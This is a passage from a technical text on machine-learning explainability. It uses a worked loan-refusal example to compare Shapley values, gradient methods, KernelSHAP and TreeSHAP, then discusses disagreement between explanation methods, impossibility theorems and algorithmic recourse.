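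The measure can also make a model seem more interpretable than it is. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model with 500 features, but that reason might contain 300 of them.

Barceló and colleagues reply in the published paper that they study how a formal notion of interpretability correlates with common beliefs about a subjective one, and that they do not claim to have found the right notion. They concede that their analysis covers only worst cases and that its results depend on the choice of queries. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, their rebuttal answered most of the criticisms convincingly.

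The reply is reasonable, but it leaves a much narrower claim than "more interpretable" suggests. The theorems establish when software can efficiently compute an explanation with a guarantee, which matters to a lender that must explain thousands of decisions. Agreement with a common belief is weak evidence about people, since the belief may be wrong. Human performance would be a better test. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, people simulated trees more accurately than logistic regressions, a difference that the theorems neither predict nor rule out.

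## Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

The algorithms behind the complexity theorems need a complete description of the model. An applicant never has one, and neither does a bank that buys its credit scores from a supplier. Explanation methods also differ in how much of the model a person must see to use them.

*Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* and Carrillo and colleagues define model-agnostic methods by the access to the model they need, as the earlier sections did. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, instead call a method model-agnostic if it works on several types of model. The two definitions usually classify a method the same way, but they differ on methods that need gradients, which work on many types of model but require more than outputs. The access definition is more useful because access determines who can run a method.

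### Levels of access

| Access | What it allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Submitting inputs and seeing yes or no | Searching for a changed application that the lender would approve |
| Scores or probabilities | Measuring how far each change moves the output | Partial dependence, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Gradients | Getting the output's slope in every feature at once | Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients |
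| Weights and activations | Following the calculation, or part of it | Reading a linear model, TreeSHAP, finding what a neuron responds to |
| Training data as well | Tracing a prediction back to past cases | Influence functions |

The methods in the first two rows are model-agnostic. Activations, in the fourth row, are the numbers a network's units produce while processing an input.

A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. To make a saliency map, software computes the gradient of the score for a class, such as "wolf", with respect to every pixel, and shows the pixels with the steepest slopes most brightly. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients, another common refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the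 real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline.

People can also estimate gradients without access to them. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, give the standard approximation, which moves a feature a little way up and down:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

The refused applicant scores −0.35 with a debt of 21 and −0.25 with a debt of 19, so the slope for debt is −0.1 / 2 = −0.05, which equals the lender's weight. This method takes two queries per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and would need about 300,000 queries, whereas neural network software can compute all the slopes in one backward pass. For smooth models, access to gradients mainly saves time. Gradients are no use for decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost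 everywhere. *Look Who's Talking* (2021), which models defaults by small Italian firms, concludes that a formula containing the gradient is in principle not model-agnostic, because some models have no gradient.

Influence functions need the most access because they use the trained weights, the training data and the gradients of the model's errors. They estimate how a prediction would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more or less. The lender could use them to estimate which past loans contributed most to the refusal, without the slow process of deleting each loan in turn and retraining the model.

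The levels of access are not strictly ordered, since an auditor may have the training data but not the weights. Model-agnostic methods also need data. Permutation importance, for example, requires cases with known outcomes, which an outsider may lack even with unlimited queries.

### Four stages of a model-agnostic method

Scholbeck and colleagues noticed that model-agnostic methods which look unrelated go through the same stages. For a partial dependence curve of debt, these are:

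1. **Sampling.** Choose some past applicants.
2. **Intervention.** Set everyone's debt to the same value, say 20.
3. **Prediction.** Run the model on the altered applicants.
4. **Aggregation.** Average the scores, then repeat for other values of debt.

Without the averaging, the result is a set of individual curves, so the last stage here turns local explanations into a global one. LIME also follows the scheme if fitting its small linear model counts as aggregation. The third stage needs a trained model, so model-agnostic methods are always post hoc.

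Only the third stage involves the model. The analyst decides everything else, including which applicants to sample and which values to give them, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same model.

### Shapley values for the refused applicant

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a prediction, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S take the applicant's values and the others take values from a comparison group. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

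φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in it. Put another way, an analyst reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how much the average prediction moves when feature j appears, and averages this over every possible order.

Suppose that applicants have an average income of 50, a debt of 16 and 14 years of history. Their average score is 0.9. Because the lender's model is linear, each v(S) takes just one query, in which the features outside S have their average values:

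| Features with the applicant's values | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | Approve |
| Income | 0.5 | Approve |
| Debt | 0.7 | Approve |
| History | 0.3 | Approve |
| Income and debt | 0.3 | Approve |
| Income and history | −0.1 | Refuse |
| Debt and history | 0.1 | Approve |
| All three | −0.3 | Refuse |

Adding the applicant's income lowers the score by 0.4 regardless of which of the other features are already known (from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.7 to 0.3, 0.3 to −0.1, or 0.1 to −0.3), so the Shapley value of income is −0.4. The same calculation gives −0.2 for debt and −0.6 for history. Adding all three values to the average score of 0.9 gives the applicant's score of −0.3.

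Someone who knows a linear model's weights can calculate Shapley values without querying the model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that if the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For income this is 0.04 × (40 − 50) = −0.4. Their printed formula starts from the model's constant, here −1, but the Shapley values add up to the applicant's score only if it starts from the average score. Integrated Gradients gives the same three values from the model's gradients, with the average applicant as the baseline.

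The choice of comparison group affects the explanation more than the choice of route. Debt was the second-largest reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with the earlier average of 45, 15 and 10, but it is the smallest here, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

The results also depend on access to scores. If the lender returns only decisions, an analyst can count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0 and apply the formula to the last column. Income and history then get −0.5 each. Debt gets 0 because switching it between 16 and 20 never changes the decision in the table, even though lowering it to 14 would get the applicant approved.

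In models with interactions, the changes differ from one set to another, and the formula averages them. In the earlier two-input model, the prediction is x1 if x2 is 1 and −x1 if x2 is 0. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, knowing either feature alone leaves the average prediction at 0, while knowing both moves it to 0.5. Each feature therefore gets 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. The proof takes the comparison group and the way of filling in missing features as given, so it doesn't show which to use.

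### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With 30 features, there are about a billion feature sets to query. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic method, estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions for the sampled sets. Lundberg and Lee derive the weights that produce Shapley values, whereas LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Sets with very few features or nearly all of them get the largest weights. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

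KernelSHAP works on any model that returns a score, but it takes a long time to run and its results vary with the sample. Carrillo and colleagues list both drawbacks for model-agnostic methods in general.

TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and sums of trees, but it is exact and far quicker than earlier exact methods. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that the algorithm sends all sets of features through the tree at once, instead of separately, and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. For T trees with L leaves and depth D, the work grows with T × L × D². *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares this with T × L × M × 2ᴹ for the earlier methods, where M is the number of features. For 500 trees of depth 6 and 30 features, TreeSHAP takes about 10⁶ units of work instead of 10¹⁵.

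*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes that the two versions of TreeSHAP calculate slightly different quantities. The interventional version fills in missing features from a comparison group, as KernelSHAP does, so KernelSHAP's estimates approach this version's exact values when both use the same group. The path-dependent version has no comparison group. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way.

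The two versions differ when features are correlated. Suppose a tree approves only people who have both a permanent job and low debt. Half of past applicants have a permanent job, half have low debt, and 80 per cent of those with one also have the other. For a person with both, the interventional version gives each feature +0.3, which suits a rule that treats them alike. The path-dependent version gives +0.45 to the feature the tree checks first and +0.15 to the other. Rebuilding the tree in the opposite order would swap these numbers without changing any decisions.

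Carrillo and colleagues list Shapley values as model-agnostic and the software that contains TreeSHAP as model-specific, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) makes the same division. This division applies to procedures, not explanations, since the applicant's values of −0.4, −0.2 and −0.6 are the same whether they are computed from queries, gradients or weights. But some explanations, such as the path-dependent values, require access to the model's internals, because queries cannot distinguish two trees that always make the same decisions.

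### The case for ignoring the model's internals

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that separating the explanation from the model lets people choose each one separately. Developers can use whichever model predicts best. If a better one appears, they can switch to it without teaching users to read a new kind of explanation, and they can compare the two models in the same terms.

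Model-agnostic methods can also suit the explanation to the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. The number of rules in a rule-based model has to be set before training, but a separate explanation can be as long as each reader wants.

The third freedom is the choice of what the explanation refers to. Many language classifiers turn text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but LIME can still explain their predictions in words. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to explain how two very different models classify the sentence "This is not bad". One is a logistic regression on single words and the other is a neural network that uses embeddings, but both explanations are bar charts of word weights. This format is familiar to readers, but the network's chart is misleading because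 it shows "not" and "bad" as each positive when only the combination is.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that their model-agnostic approach is wrong for some uses. The law may demand an exact explanation, and a readable model is preferable where it is just as accurate. They also find it easier to build users' corrections into a model whose internals are open. Convenience is a convincing argument for leaving the choice of model free, but a method that runs on any model does not necessarily give equally good results for every model.

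### Queries about people who do not exist

When features are correlated, partial dependence and individual curves evaluate the model on unrealistic applicants. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the model has no training data for such cases. A flexible model can predict almost anything for them, so the explanation may describe behaviour that affects no real applicant.

One remedy is to make smaller changes. Accumulated local effects, a method that Scholbeck and colleagues describe, divides a feature's range into intervals and changes each person's value only to the two ends of the interval it falls in. For example, it might change a debt of 18 to 15 and 20, but not to 200. The method then averages the change in prediction within each interval and adds up the averages to draw a curve.

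For Shapley values, the usual remedy is the conditional version, which fills in missing features using only people who share the known feature values. This version can credit a feature that the model ignores. If x2 always equals x1 and the model uses only x1, learning x2 is as informative as learning x1, so each gets half the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that an analyst has to choose between evaluating the model on impossible combinations of features and crediting irrelevant ones, unless the features are independent, in which case the two versions agree. They propose that researchers always report which version they used.

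*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that the conditional version does not solve a related problem either. If two correlated features play the same role in the data, then for any model that ranks one higher, there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher. In the paper's experiments, the order flipped about half the time with either version. Conditional values can separate the two features when their effects differ. As with other cases of the Rashomon effect, the flipping matters more to a scientist than to a refused applicant.

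### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

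Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to build six measures of agreement, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and the share that also match in rank or sign. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 per cent of the top features in the same position. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked on large patches, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, was 0.001. Model-specific methods can therefore disagree with each other too.

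Some of it has an innocent cause, which even the lender's model can show:

| Method | Income | Debt | History | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.04 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Effect of one more thousand, or one more year |
| Gradient × input | +1.6 | −1.0 | +0.1 | Difference from an applicant with zero for everything |
| Shapley value | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Difference from the average applicant |

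Income has the smallest number in the first row and the largest in the second, and changes sign in the third. All nine numbers are correct. In Krishna and colleagues' results for tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree, as one would expect if the two pairs measure different things.

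People who use the methods do not seem to resolve disagreements this way. In a survey by the same researchers, 86 per cent of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of deciding. When participants chose between conflicting explanations, KernelSHAP was especially popular.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can trade some accuracy for more agreement. But methods can agree and all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns, so agreement is a questionable training objective. The same paper treats strong disagreement as a sign that a single explanation needs further checks. Herbinger and colleagues narrow the problem by excluding comparisons between local and global explanations, which were never meant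 to match. The remaining disagreement comes from how the methods fill in missing features and treat interactions.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found on 24 datasets that models with the same predictions can have very different attributions, mostly when they belong to different classes, such as trees and linear models. A method that uses only queries must give the same result for two models that agree on every possible input. If it gives different results, the models must differ on some inputs outside the test data, quite possibly on the artificial inputs the method creates.

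Developers can also build a model that misleads methods such as LIME and SHAP, according to research that Krishna and colleagues review.

### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, four based on queries and four on gradients, all fit a linear model to the black box near one case. They attribute the disagreement between the methods to differences in what each counts as near and how it measures the error.

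By their "no free lunch" theorem, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. Here d is the smallest worst-case error that any model of the explanation's type can achieve over all inputs. In the two-input model, the explanation "the prediction rises one for one with x1" is perfect among cases with x2 = 1 but wrong by up to 2 among the others. No linear model can keep its error below 1 everywhere, so d is 1, and the explanation's worst error of 2 is above the theorem's minimum.

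The theorem is trivial if d is 0, which happens when the black box is as simple as the explanation. It is a weak result even when d is not 0, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from anything the applicant cares about. The practical lesson is to choose the neighbourhood before the method.

Han and colleagues add a test that if the black box is linear, the explanation should recover it. On a linear regression for life expectancy, plain gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs. They therefore recommend gradients or SmoothGrad for continuous features, and LIME or KernelSHAP for yes-or-no features. This advice suits someone who wants the weights. The refused applicant's comparison with the average is a different quantity, so it doesn't need to recover them.

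They also compared methods by altering the features that each one ranked as unimportant and checking how little the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they set those features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. A benchmark that uses only one kind of change will therefore favour one group of methods.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

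*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature gets the number that its own curve would get alone.

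Even for a model with one input, an attribution from a complete method does not show whether raising the input slightly would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose x is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and consider a case at x = 0.5. The model f = x predicts 0.5 there and 0 on average, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 0.5. A second model rises in a straight line from −2 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1. It also predicts 0.5 for this case and 0 on average, so the attribution is again 0.5. However, raising x slightly increases the first model's prediction and lowers the second's.

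The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". The rates of correct answers that the rule can guarantee under each description add up to at most 100 per cent, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

The first assumption is that the comparison group includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the case and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not. In the lender's linear model, for example, dividing each feature's attribution by the applicant's difference from the average gives that feature's weight.

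"Guaranteed" here means true for every model in the family, including ones that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The problem the theorem describes therefore also occurs in trained models, at least for these questions.

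Later papers sometimes describe the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But SHAP does satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what people can infer from a method's output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that linear explanations fail on highly complicated models, and proves that they also fail on simple functions with one group of correlated features. This criticism is only partly fair, because the second model above is itself simple, with just two straight pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* gives one number to a whole group of features, which avoids dividing credit that belongs to them jointly.

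Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer methods that look inside the model. Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients but fails along with SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly many times instead. If the output can change no faster than the feature, and the question is whether a 5 per cent change in the feature can move the output by 1 per cent, then by their formula five random queries detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time and never give a false positive. For ten features that vary together, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time. Their settings for KernelSHAP, with 500 sets of features and 100 comparison cases, could use up to 50,000 queries per explanation.

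The refused applicant needs far fewer queries. One application with a debt of 14,000 and everything else unchanged would show whether paying off 6,000 is enough for approval, even if the lender answers only yes or no.

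## Explanations a person can act on to change a decision

Suppose the refused applicant learns that the lender's model would have approved them with a debt of 14,000. This may be true, but the applicant may not have the 6,000 needed to pay their debt down to that level, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time they do. Researchers who work on recourse study when a true statement about a model is also advice that a person can follow successfully.

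### From counterfactual explanations to feasible actions

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling someone with an income of £30,000 that the lender would have approved them at £45,000. They called such a statement a counterfactual explanation, and ideally it would change the applicant's data as little as possible. If f is the model, x the applicant and x′ a changed version of the applicant, the task is to

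minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so a company can give it without describing the model's internal logic.

Which change is smallest depends on the units. With money in thousands, the lender's model would approve the applicant if income rose by 7.5, debt fell by 6 or history grew by 6 years. If distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, debt and history tie for the smallest change. If the lender recorded debt in single units of currency, the change in debt would be 6,000, and six more years of history would be the smallest change.

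The nearest x′ may also be someone the applicant cannot become, such as a younger person. Wachter and colleagues noted that the usefulness of a counterfactual depends on which features can change, and suggested offering several, but their definition does not exclude impossible changes. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, added the missing condition. In their version, recourse is the action a that solves

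minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where a lists a change to each feature and A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. For example, age cannot change, education can only rise, and the number of credit cards must stay a whole number. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population, which removes the problem with units. By default they treat a shift of ten percentiles as equally hard for every feature, though an expert can adjust this.

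The formula also makes it possible to show that someone has no recourse. An unrestricted search that suggests only a change of age may have missed a feasible change. For linear models, Ustun and colleagues' software either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that there is none, which took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. The problem is harder for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues proved that even finding the smallest change is NP-complete for them.

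### When one change causes another

Adding a to x assumes that the other features stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person with a salary of 75,000 dollars and 25,000 in the bank. The lender approves if salary + 5 × balance is at least 225,000, so this person is 25,000 short. The counterfactual explanations are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if people in this position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance, which increases the total by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000. The 25,000 raise in the first counterfactual explanation is then two and a half times as large as necessary.

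Side effects can also make the advice fail. If the refused applicant clears 6,000 of debt by closing their oldest account, and this shortens their recorded history from 2 years to 1, their score ends at −0.05 and the lender refuses them again.

Karimi and colleagues therefore treat an action as an intervention. The person sets some features to new values, a causal model predicts how the other features change, and the lender's model scores the result. They prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual explanation produces the predicted x′ only if the changed features do not affect other features.

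This version needs a causal model, which lenders rarely have. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested recourse methods on three real datasets but could include a causal method for only one. However, some effects are simple enough to include without a full model. If paying off debt takes the applicant a year, their history also grows from 2 years to 3, so the debt has to fall by only 5,000.

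None of these formulas specifies how to carry out the change. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "directive explanation" only for an explanation that recommends specific actions. For the applicant, whose counterfactual is "owe 14,000", a directive explanation would be "pay off 500 a month for a year".

### Why the largest reason may be the wrong one to act on

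Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's short credit history contributed most to the low score and their debt contributed least. But the applicant may be able to pay off 6,000 of debt, and they cannot build six years of credit history any faster.

The two rankings differ because the attributions depend on the applicant's distance from the average, while the change needed for approval is the shortfall in the score divided by the feature's weight. Debt and history have weights of the same size, so either one would have to change by 6 units. But the applicant is 12 years below the average history and 4,000 above the average debt, so history gets three times the attribution.

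Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a number that is closer to what the applicant needs. A feature's responsiveness is the share of feasible changes to that feature, including any effects on other features, that lead to approval. Suppose the applicant wants a loan within two years. By then they could have any whole number from 0 to 19 as their debt, any from 41 to 60 as their income, and 3 or 4 years of history. Treating the features separately gives:

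| Feature | Attribution | Change needed | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | −0.6 | 6 more years | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Income | −0.4 | 7.5 more | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Debt | −0.2 | 6 less | 15 of 20 (75%) |

For this applicant, responsiveness ranks the features in the opposite order from the attributions. Both columns are correct, but only responsiveness accounts for what the applicant can change.

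One weakness of responsiveness is that it depends on the assumed limits on how much each feature can change. If income could rise to a million, almost every possible raise would lead to approval and income would score nearly 100 per cent, but the applicant would be no closer to getting a raise. The basic score also ignores effort, so a feature can be highly responsive and still very hard to change.

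### How often the stated reasons help

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and gave each refused person up to four reasons, as American lenders commonly do. They then checked every feasible change to each feature. The figures below are for logistic regression, as percentages of the people refused:

| | HELOC (home equity loans) | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
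|---|---|---|---|
| Could win approval by changing one feature | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| SHAP named such a feature | 22.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| LIME named such a feature | 7.3 | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| SHAP, changeable features only | 29.7 | 34.9 | 66.9 |

On HELOC, 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of LIME explanations named no feature that could change the decision by itself. These figures overstate the methods' failures, because 59.0 per cent of the people refused had no such feature. Among the rest, SHAP missed every such feature for 45 per cent and LIME for 82 per cent. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, improved SHAP's results but did not solve the problem, because a changeable feature may still make no difference to a particular person's decision.

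Even a responsive feature can mislead applicants if the letter omits the direction or size of the change needed. With a more complex model, XGBoost, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. Another could get approved by reducing their use of available credit from 99 per cent to 66 per cent, but not to 55 per cent. These are faults in the model as much as in the explanation. The lender could prevent the first fault by requiring in training that the score never fall as income rises.

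Some people who are refused credit cannot win approval by any combination of feasible changes. With logistic regression on HELOC, this was true of 22.2 per cent of those refused, and another 36.8 per cent had to change at least two features together. With XGBoost on the same data, 53.1 per cent could not win approval. These estimates are optimistic because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone, not ones that a particular person could not afford.

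Developers can unintentionally remove recourse when they make a model easier to read. Ustun and colleagues trained credit models with increasingly strong lasso penalties, which make a linear model shorter. The penalty barely affected the error rate, but under the strong penalties some people lost all recourse, and the median change required of those who still had it rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. One cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults could restore recourse to the people affected. Ustun and colleagues do not claim that shorter models generally offer less recourse.

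### Advice that expires

A debt of 14,000 gives the applicant a score of exactly 0. If the lender retrains its model and the constant moves from −1 to −1.1, an applicant who follows the explanation will still fall short by 0.1. Paying off 8,000 instead of 6,000 would protect against this change, but it costs a third more. Rawal and colleagues show that this trade-off is general under simplifying assumptions: the smaller the change a recourse requires, the more likely a new model is to invalidate it.

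In their experiments, failure rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For bail decisions, they trained one model on data from 1978 and another on data from 1980. With logistic regression, 97 to 98 per cent of the changes that would have secured a favourable decision from the first model failed under the second, but with XGBoost less than 1 per cent did. After a correction to the German credit data, the rates for logistic regression were 4 to 8 per cent. A model's accuracy was of little use in predicting these failures, since both logistic regressions for bail were at least 94 per cent accurate.

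Robust recourse is the action requiring the least effort that would also lead to approval under a set of plausible future models, or at least a chosen share of them. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives an algorithm for finding this action for linear and closely related models, and notes that protecting against model changes can substantially increase the effort required.

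The extra effort is not spread evenly between groups. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested three robust methods on 39 datasets. Advice stayed valid after retraining more often when it sent people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate. In most real data, those regions reflect the majority's behaviour. In most of the datasets where they could compare groups, the settings that kept more advice valid also widened the gap in burden between groups. Burden here combines how often the model refuses a group's members with how much they would have to change.

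Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the burden by training several equally accurate models, which usually exist, and deploying the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If a random new model would keep one person's advice valid with probability p, at least one of k independently chosen models would do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 99.9 per cent for p = 0.5 and k = 10.

That guarantee covers one person at a time, but the lender has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 models still kept more advice valid, and choosing from 100 kept even more. The gains were largest where a moderate share of the advice would have stayed valid anyway. A lender using this rule to choose between its original model and the equally accurate one that ignores debt would favour the original, because applicants have been paying off debt on its advice.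 The approach doesn't help someone who makes the same improvements but applies to another lender.

### Gaming the score

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to screen software engineers by their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant could earn a master's degree, which teaches them something, or run a tool that posts trivial changes every day. If many people choose the tool, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model no longer relies on it, and the company rejects them again.

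König and colleagues compared methods that look for the change in prediction requiring the least effort with one that recommends only actions likely to make the applicant qualified. In a test based on college admissions data, retraining the model reduced the acceptance rate of people who followed the prediction-focused methods by nearly 80 per cent, but did not change the rate for people who followed the other method. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes require less effort, so the test shows that such advice can fail badly but doesn't measure how often this happens.

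Recommending real improvements can also fail once the model is retrained. In one example constructed by König and colleagues, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts groups in which at least half are. Rejected applicants have no degree and tend to be less able, so only 18 per cent of them are qualified even after earning a degree. Once they earn degrees and make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of degree holders who are active on GitHub drops to about 43 per cent, and the new model rejects everyone in that group. König and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain assumptions about how the features arise, and it did not happen in any of their experiments.

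Credit scores have the same weakness. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without spending more. Someone who owes 2,000 against a limit of 4,000 uses half of their credit. If the limit rises to 8,000, they use a quarter of it but owe the same amount.

Whether a change counts as gaming can depend on how the person makes it. If the refused applicant pays off 6,000 from their wages, their credit risk falls. If they borrow the 6,000 from a relative and the loan never appears in their credit record, their score rises by the same 0.3 but they owe as much as before. A list of approved features cannot distinguish these cases. Ustun and colleagues suggest instead measuring the incentive to game the model, by comparing how difficult recourse is through features that affect creditworthiness with how difficult it is when people can also change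 easily manipulated ones.

### What the advice gives away, and who pays for it

Lenders also worry that detailed advice will let people reconstruct their models. For the three-feature model this is a serious concern. From "7.5 more income, 6 less debt or 6 more years", someone who knows that the model is a weighted sum can work out that a thousand of income is worth 0.8 of a thousand of debt, and a year of history is worth a whole one. The applicant's own figures give 0.8 × 40 − 20 + 2 = 14, which is 6 short, so the rule must be

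approve if 0.8 × income − debt + years of history ≥ 20

One letter has revealed the entire decision rule, whereas a letter about a large neural network would reveal far less. Secrecy is therefore a better objection to explaining simple models than complex ones. This is awkward for lenders, because simple models are also the easiest for people to check. Ustun and colleagues suggest calculating how many such explanations someone would need to reconstruct a model, so that a company can judge the risk.

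Some people must change more than others to get a favorable decision. This is a more serious objection because it affects people who follow the advice honestly. Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model on data that excluded everyone under 35, to imitate how lenders' records under-represent young adults. The median young adult had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. The researchers had adjusted both models to approve the same share of people overall. In another experiment, men and women with similar predicted risk had to make changes of different sizes, even though the model did not use gender.

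A percentile is still an imperfect measure of effort. Any formula that uses only the lender's features would rate paying off 6,000 as equally hard for two people, even if one has savings and the other has children to support.

### Changing a decision and contesting it

Wachter and colleagues distinguish three purposes of an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and changing a future one. An applicant who pays off debt to qualify for a later loan accepts the lender's rule, whereas one who contests the decision claims that the lender used a wrong figure or that the rule itself is unacceptable.

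The best explanation for one purpose can be useless for another. Cheon and colleagues construct a dataset on which the most accurate model approves people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000 and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. A 65-year-old can't act on the explanation "You would have been approved if you were younger", but may need it for a discrimination complaint. Advice to save more would be worse than useless, because the model would refuse them however much they saved.

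Cheon and colleagues suggest that when no feasible change by the applicant could reverse a decision, lenders should withhold the usual explanation and notify developers or regulators. This avoids false hope, but it could also leave the 65-year-old without evidence of why the lender refused. It would be better for the lender to report the influence of age in a letter and state that no change would help, because this would provide that evidence without giving false hope.

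Telling refused applicants that they have a "short credit history" does little to help them qualify, but it gives them a reason to check whether the lender recorded the right number of years. To challenge the rule itself, they need to know how it treats people like them, which a list of feasible changes may not show.

### What the law requires

The main American and European rules require reasons or explanations, but none requires a lender to identify a change the applicant can make or to honour its advice later.

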